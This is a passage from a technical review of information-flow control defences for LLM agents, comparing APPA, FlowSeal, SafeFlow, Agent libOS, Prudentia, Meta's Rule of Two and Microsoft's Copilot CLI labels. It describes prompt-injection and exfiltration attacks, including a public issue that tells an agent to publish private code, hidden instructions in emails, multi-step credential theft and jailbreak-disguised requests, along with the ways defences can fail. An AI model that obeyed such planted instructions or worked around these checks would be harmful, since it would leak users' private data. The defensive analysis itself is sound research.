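- The agent can complete a missing prerequisite, such as logging a contract for review before sending its terms to a client.
- A child branch can make a read that would otherwise restrict the parent's context.

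An approval applies to one exact call, including its recipient and content. The agent can't reuse the approval, and the context label doesn't change. If an attacker later persuades the agent to change the recipient, the new call needs its own approval.

A child branch starts with a copy of the parent's history and label. If it started with a clean label, the agent could remove the label from a secret by having a child repeat it. As the child reads, only its own label becomes more restrictive. The parent can discard the child and leave its own context unchanged, or accept a labelled result and take on that label. The parent can also require a result in a fixed shape, which it must choose before the child reads anything. The shape may include Booleans, numbers within limits and choices from a list, but no free text.

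In the ledger example, the agent could create a child to read the supplier's email and classify it as "delivery notice", "disputed amount" or "other". The email's text would disappear with the child. The parent could still send the total to the accountant if the developer has allowed the child's answer to enter the parent's context under the parent's label.

The agent has to create the branch before it reads the email. If the email is already in the parent's history, any child branch inherits the email's label, and the message to the accountant needs an approval or a transformation.

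Discarding a child doesn't undo actions it has completed, such as sending an email. APPA records these actions in a log that the parent and all its children share, so an agent can't use a child to get around a rule that permits only one release of a document.

### How well recovery works

The paper tests APPA on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, covers poisoned memory, hijacked decisions and stolen data. The paper's own benchmark, Bench-Corp, has 20 office tasks. In one task, the agent has to confirm that an employee's confidential record exists and later send a routine message to the whole company. If it reads the record in its main context, it can no longer send the message.

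The tests used three recent models and two sets of instructions, one ordinary and one that encourages the agent to follow instructions it finds in data. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and instructions, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On AgentThreatBench, the attacks succeeded against unprotected agents in 40% to 69% of runs when the instructions encouraged the agent to comply.

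With ordinary instructions, the percentage of completed tasks was as follows:

| Model | AgentThreatBench, unprotected | AgentThreatBench, APPA | Bench-Corp, unprotected | Bench-Corp, APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3 | 69.2 | 90 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.5 | 64.2 | 88 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.7 | 75.8 | 93 | 89 |

APPA thus lowered scores by about 18 points on average on AgentThreatBench, but by less than 2 on Bench-Corp. Scoring explains part of the loss on AgentThreatBench. In three of the memory tasks, APPA usually returned a correct answer in the fixed format, but the benchmark required an exact phrase. The difference is still a reason for caution, because the researchers designed Bench-Corp together with APPA, to test the mechanisms that APPA provides. The corresponding author's address is also at Archestra, an AI company, so the work isn't a disinterested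 evaluation.

Removing parts of the system gave the most useful result for over-tainting. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, utility fell from 88.0% to 56.5% without child branches, and to 35.0% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in either case. Most of the utility therefore came from recovery, although the size of the drop depends on the researchers' choice of tasks that require recovery. They also ran the full system earlier than the two reduced versions, so the comparison is not strict.

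The comparison with Fides is not very informative. Two versions that used Fides mechanisms completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. But their policies did not include Bench-Corp's rules on exact recipients, the order of steps or outside approval, so these versions could not enforce those rules.

The researchers left out AgentDojo for two reasons. First, none of the AgentDojo attacks they tried succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna even without a defence, so a defence could not have improved on that. Second, most AgentDojo tasks end with the action the agent read the data for, and a clean parent context is only useful if the agent has something else to do afterwards.

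Zero attacks in 1,320 runs is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the runs repeat just 44 task designs. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee depends on correct tool declarations and on the programs that transform data.

### Tasks that resist separation

Some tasks require one context to hold both sources. Suppose the supplier claims by email that a delivery was intact when it left, and the user asks whether the firm's own warehouse records support this. One child could read the email and another the records, but neither could identify which details matter. The email might mention a pallet number that appears in the records next to a note about damage. If the parent asks about pallet numbers, the children can answer separately. Otherwise, one model has to read both texts, and its conclusion carries both labels.

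Those labels can be exactly right. In one Bench-Corp task, the user asks the agent to combine project codes from a personnel file and a finance file, then send the result to the chief financial officer, who may read both files, and the controller, who may not. The correct result is to send the message to the chief financial officer and block the one to the controller, however the agent divides the reading between contexts.

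A separate context prevents what *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls "attribution confusion", in which an agent mistakes an attacker's text for its user's instructions. But a child's answer can still be false, as a quarantined model's can. In the bug-report example from *L3M*, a hostile page can still determine which of the three words the acting agent receives. If one of those words causes the agent to withdraw a software release, whoever wrote the page can get the release withdrawn.

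APPA's fixed formats have the same limit, and the paper leaves the developer to decide whether a child's answer counts as trusted. An untrusted answer makes the parent untrusted as soon as the parent reads it, but if the answer counts as trusted, the agent can act on it even if an attacker chose it.

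## Lowering a label by rule or by human approval

Hidden variables, influence estimates and separate contexts all slow the rise of labels, but some tasks require sending data where an accurate label forbids it. For example, the ledger total minus the amount a supplier disputes correctly carries the label (U, {user}), so an agent that only joined labels could never send it to the accountant. A person, or a rule that a person wrote in advance, has to lower the label first.

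### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification means deliberately lowering a confidentiality label, for example by adding someone to a document's reader set. Endorsement means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted. Sending the adjusted total may require both, because the accountant must become a permitted reader and the supplier's amount must count as trusted.

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, a 2009 survey of research on releasing secrets, sort the goals of that research by four questions: what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system, and when. Endorsement can be described in the same way. For the adjusted total, the answers might be:

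| Question | Declassifying the total | Endorsing the disputed amount |
|---|---|---|
| What | One number, not the ledger or the email | One number, no larger than the ledger total |
| Who | The user | The user |
| Where | In a message to the accountant | In the subtraction |
| When | Once, after the user has seen the figure | Once, after the user has checked the invoice |

Leaving any of these unrestricted can defeat the limits on the others. A rule that allows one number per message but doesn't limit how many messages are sent would let an agent send out the whole ledger, one entry at a time.

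### Robust declassification

Sabelfeld and Sands worry mainly that an attacker might take over the release mechanism and extract more information than intended. Robust declassification prevents this by requiring that an attacker can't influence what is released.

Costa and colleagues point out that the rule on consequential actions, used without the confidentiality rule, is a form of robust declassification, because data can then be sent outside its reader set only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it.

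Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 account of prototypes that grew out of this research, includes such a policy for posting to a channel in Teams, the company's chat service:

1. If the agent's context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, fetch the list of channel members. If they may all read the content, allow the message.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the members who would gain access.

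The policy refuses a message outright only when it can't make the comparison in step 2. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for agents that use a web browser, has a similar rule. Data may go to any site if neither the context nor the call's input, including values passed in variables, contains untrusted information. Otherwise it may go only to authorised sites, and the user must approve any call that fails the check.

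Such a rule protects against attackers but not against the model's own mistakes. In another Microsoft example, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. After the agent has read both emails, its reply to Marco has the reader set

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

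so the agent may not send it without approval. But if the company labelled all internal mail as trusted and used the Teams policy for email, step 1 would allow the reply. The policy would presume that Alex wanted to share the figures, although the model had simply misjudged what to include.

The condition is hardest to meet when a model that has read untrusted text proposes the release. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's email and then proposes sending the supplier the full ledger, on the grounds that the supplier needs it to reconcile the accounts. The proposal, the recipient and the reason all come from a model call that included the email, so all three are untrusted. If a rule accepts the reason, the supplier has influenced the release.

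One solution is to decide what to release before the agent reads the email, as a plan written in advance does. Another is to let someone else decide, based on evidence that the email can't alter, such as the data's labels and the recipient's identity. This second solution doesn't fully meet the condition, because the email can still determine which release the agent proposes, and whoever decides can only refuse bad proposals.

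### Four answers to who decides

Several designs from 2026 take the second approach. FlowSeal, by Shim and colleagues, gives the decision to a separate model. *SafeFlow*, by Dai, Ying and colleagues, uses fixed rules. Agent libOS, a runtime by Zhang, requires a person to approve each exceptional release. Prudentia, a planner that Kolluri and colleagues built on Fides, lets the user endorse a whole document.

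| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowSeal | A separate model, or the data's owner | The protected records and the exact text to be sent | Approval by the model covers one write; the owner's consent clears the recipient for those records |
| SafeFlow | Fixed rules | Labels and the path the data took | A model's explanation can't remove it |
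| Agent libOS | A person | One exact payload and recipient | It stays the same |
| Prudentia | The user | The untrusted document | The document becomes trusted |

### A separate model as checker

FlowSeal is meant for personal assistants that hold someone's private records and exchange messages with outsiders. In its threat model, attackers use ordinary requests rather than planted instructions, and the agent fails to recognise that these requests call for private data. For example, an outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and that part requires somebody's medical history.

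FlowSeal intercepts every tool call in ordinary code. Once the agent has read a protected record, the system treats everything it writes as derived from that record. It allows a write with content c to a destination d only if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

The `declassify` function calls a model with the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation. The model returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.

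The shared-document attack extracted 52.2% of the sensitive items against a defence written into the agent's own instructions, and 0.5% against FlowSeal. For the attack in which an agent reveals genuine records by refusing to delete them, the corresponding figures were 75.6% and 2.3%. Across all eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%.

Shim and colleagues also replaced the checker with fixed answers, which gives a rare measurement of how much conservative labels hinder an agent when nothing is released. The harmless tasks were 105 requests that didn't call for private data, each run three times.

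| Checker | Items leaked to the shared-document attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Separate model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |

With a checker that always blocked, the agent completed no tasks. The agent had access to protected records, every recipient was unknown to the system, and the simulated data owners ignored all requests for consent. This setup made the outcome likely, but the blocked replies did not need the private data, so over-tainting was the cause. The separate model recovered most of the lost tasks. The leak rate was 1.3% even when every such write was blocked, which suggests that differences of about one percentage point in this table mean little. The separate model's check can be wrong, like any check made by a model, and the paper's confidentiality theorem excludes cases where it is.

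FlowSeal did worse when disclosure was the right outcome. In a further test where the data owner agreed whenever the agent asked, FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% for defences that rely on prompts. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, 0.71 times per run instead of about once. Less frequent requests can't fully explain the gap, because the agent also completed fewer disclosures per request with FlowSeal, about 0.46 compared with at least 0.64 with the other defences.

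The Fides paper shows that the system's planning loop checks each call against the policy. The model chooses which calls to request and which variables to open, but it can't make a failing call pass. Shim and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that the model performs all policy enforcement in Fides. They did not run Fides in their experiments.

Fides could still miss some of their attacks for other reasons. The agent that refuses to delete genuine records leaks them through its choice of actions, which is an implicit flow that explicit secrecy doesn't cover. And if a developer passed an outsider's messages to the agent as user messages, Fides would treat them as trusted, and the benchmark policy for sending text would allow the disclosure.

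### Fixed rules and single-use releases

SafeFlow, by Dai and colleagues, addresses harmful tasks that several agents divide into innocent-looking steps. For example, one agent reads a password file, another rewrites the contents, and a third emails them. The system attaches labels such as "credential access" and "external send" to the steps and passes these labels along with the work. It holds back any irreversible action until it has examined the whole path that led to that action.

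Fixed rules then block an action if data from a protected source would leave the system, or if untrusted content has reached the part that plans the work. They allow other irreversible actions only if the task requires them and the target is authorised. A model may cite passages as evidence, but its explanation can't clear a taint.

Deterministic rules prevent an agent from persuading the system to lower a label. However, models assign the initial labels, plan the subtasks and reconstruct what each agent did, and the rules are deterministic only once those records exist. If a model fails to label a credential, that has the same effect as clearing it.

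On four benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of cases on average, down from 69.3% without a defence. When the researchers also disguised the requests with known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), up to 32.3% succeeded. The agents completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% without the defence, and the false alarm rate was about 6%. These are good results for a filter, but they fall short of the guarantee that label checks can give when the labels are correct.

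The default rules are also strict about secrets and, read literally, contain no exception for protected data that is meant to be shared outside. If the ledger counted as a protected source, the agent could not email its total to an outside accountant, even if the user asked it to.

Agent libOS allows such an exception when data is too sensitive for a recipient's normal clearance but within the maximum set for that recipient. The runtime can then request a one-time release from a person. The release is tied to the exact content, the recipient, the versions of the source files, their labels and a deadline. The runtime checks these again just before sending and then marks the release as used. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the runtime also treats the release as used, so that the agent doesn't send the message twice.

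The data keeps its label, so the next message needs its own release. This resembles the single-call approvals in *APPA*. Approving a disclosure also doesn't make the data trusted, so the person who approves it can't waive an action's requirement for high integrity. Lowering a label permanently takes a separate administrative right, which the agent can't request through its standard memory tools.

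Zhang reports that the runtime passed all 33 of its safety tasks, with no unauthorised effect and no wrongful refusal among 119 recorded effects. These tests ran scripted plans, so they measure the runtime and not a model's judgement. All 12 further runs with a real model were safe and successful. The evaluation didn't measure how often a person had to approve a release, although the need for these approvals is the main expected drawback of a design that never lowers labels.

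### Endorsing a document or approving each call

Prudentia lowers the label on the data itself. If the user endorses a document, its text enters the history as trusted. The planner can also open the document without asking for endorsement, which taints the context but doesn't interrupt the user.

Kolluri and colleagues describe a run in which it was better not to ask for endorsement. The user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The planner would only have to display information afterwards, so it opened the calendar entries and the email without asking. Endorsement would have required a decision from the user for no benefit.

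The planner decides whether to request endorsement before it reads the document, so the document can't influence that decision. If the planner reads a document without endorsement and later requests approval for a payment, the text may already have shaped the request. In this respect, endorsement comes closer to the robust condition than payment approval does.

But a mistaken endorsement does more damage. If an email lists ten tasks and an attacker has hidden an eleventh at the bottom, a user who skims the email and endorses it authorises all eleven. A user who approves each call separately would see the eleventh request on its own, though after ten harmless ones they may not read it. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system with a similar endorsement step and the same risk. When the untrusted agent's answer contains a prompt, the user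 must confirm that they fully trust it before the system copies the text unchanged into the trusted agent's context.

Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent step for secrets. They argue that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so users should approve individual calls rather than declassify a document for all purposes.

### How over-tainting multiplies requests

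If the system asks the user when a check fails, over-tainting produces unnecessary questions. Suppose an agent reads ten emails from ten people, each with the reader set {user, sender}, and then writes ten replies. The intersection of the ten sets is {user}, so under the confidentiality rule every reply needs approval, even if each one uses only the email it answers. If the agent handled each email in a fresh context, each reply would keep the reader set {user, sender} and none would need approval.

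Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests on AgentDojo. Each cell below shows the total number of requests across all completed tasks, followed by the percentage of tasks completed without any request.

| Model | Approval for every consequential call | Basic planner with label checks | Fides | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 / 28.0% | 39.4 / 38.4% | 7.8 / 50.3% | 23.8 / 42.5% |
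| o3-mini | 48.2 / 24.3% | 32.4 / 35.5% | 18.8 / 50.1% | 16.4 / 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 / 32.8% | 34.6 / 42.5% | 36.8 / 53.2% | 19.2 / 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 / 35.1% | 40.4 / 43.4% | 41.3 / 57.1% | 7.3 / 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about one request for every eleven completed tasks, while the basic planner with label checks needed more than one for every two. Avoiding over-tainting accounts for only part of this improvement, because one endorsement can grant as much as several approvals. Prudentia also depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without help than Fides did, and its runs cost roughly two to two and a half times as much.

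The low figure of 7.8 requests for Fides with GPT-4o is misleading because it covers only completed tasks. That agent completed just 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for the basic planner.

Allowing a single approval per task often raises the completion rate substantially. With GPT-5, the basic planner with label checks completed 43.4% of tasks with no approvals, 66.2% with at most one approval per task, and 72.3% with unlimited approvals. If people could be relied on to judge one request per task carefully, over-tainting would be only a nuisance in short tasks like these.

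The study counts the approval requests in runs without attacks and assumes that the user approves them. It also assumes, without testing it, that a user would notice and refuse every harmful call caused by an attack. Its finding that no attack succeeds depends partly on that assumption.

Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many security prompts that they approve them without thinking. The two works they cite date from 2011 and 2016, long before LLM agents. Microsoft also writes that human approval "erodes vigilance" but gives no measurements. The effect is plausible given experience with warnings in other software, but these sources don't show how quickly it sets in for people who supervise agents or how many attacks they then let through.

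Reducing the number of approval requests may make users less likely to approve an attack out of habit. Suppose a user gets 40 requests a day and one in 2,000 comes from an attack. The user then sees one attack every 50 days, among 1,999 harmless requests. If better labels cut the total to 7 requests a day without removing the attack, it would be one of 350 requests over the same 50 days.

An attacker who has influenced a call may also have influenced the text that the user reads before approving it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the user the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't change, but they leave the design of such a dialog to future work. The Teams policy moves toward this by listing the people who would gain access.

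### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who don't want to track labels can use the *Agents Rule of Two*, which Meta proposed in 2025. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and can't be split between sessions, the agent needs supervision, such as human approval.

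This amounts to a session label with three yes-or-no marks. A developer can easily apply it when designing a product, since the list of tools often shows which properties an agent will have. It also over-taints more than the label checks in Fides. The agent that sends the ledger total to the accountant and then reads the supplier's email has all three properties in one session, so it needs supervision. Fides allows the same sequence, because the agent sends the total before it reads any untrusted text.

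Splitting the work between two sessions solves this, unless the agent needs the email's contents to decide what to send. In that case, the rule still requires a person or another reliable check.

### What has been deployed

Microsoft describes software that developers can try, most of it experimental or optional. Its researchers worked with GitHub to add information-flow control to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users turn it on with an experimental setting. The program then keeps one context label, updates it after every tool result, and checks it before calls to selected GitHub tools. The check doesn't yet cover all tools, or any tools from other suppliers' servers.

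GitHub's tool server can supply the labels if a developer enables them. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. In a known attack, a public issue contains instructions for an agent to publish private code. Once the agent has read both the issue and the code, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting publicly. The policy doesn't interrupt an agent that works only on public repositories or only on private ones.

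These labels are coarse. A maintainer's comment in a project's public repository is labeled untrusted, just like a stranger's, while anything in a private repository is labeled trusted, whoever wrote it. Copilot CLI also keeps a single context label that rises with every result, so it should over-taint in much the same way as the basic planner.

The Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a security module that can hide untrusted results in variables and query them through a quarantined model. When a call breaks a policy, the developer can choose whether the agent asks a person to approve it or blocks it.

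Most tool servers supply no labels, so Microsoft has also released an open-source gateway that adds them. For each tool, a developer must describe the format of its results, write a function that carries labels from its arguments to its results, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests inferring cautious labels from the descriptions that some tools already carry, which saves work but increases over-tainting. For example, everything from a tool that reaches the open internet would be marked as untrusted.

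Microsoft's future directions include finer labels, typed answers and planners that take the policies into account. It also plans to propose a common label format to the Model Context Protocol community, so that tools and agents from different suppliers can exchange labels.
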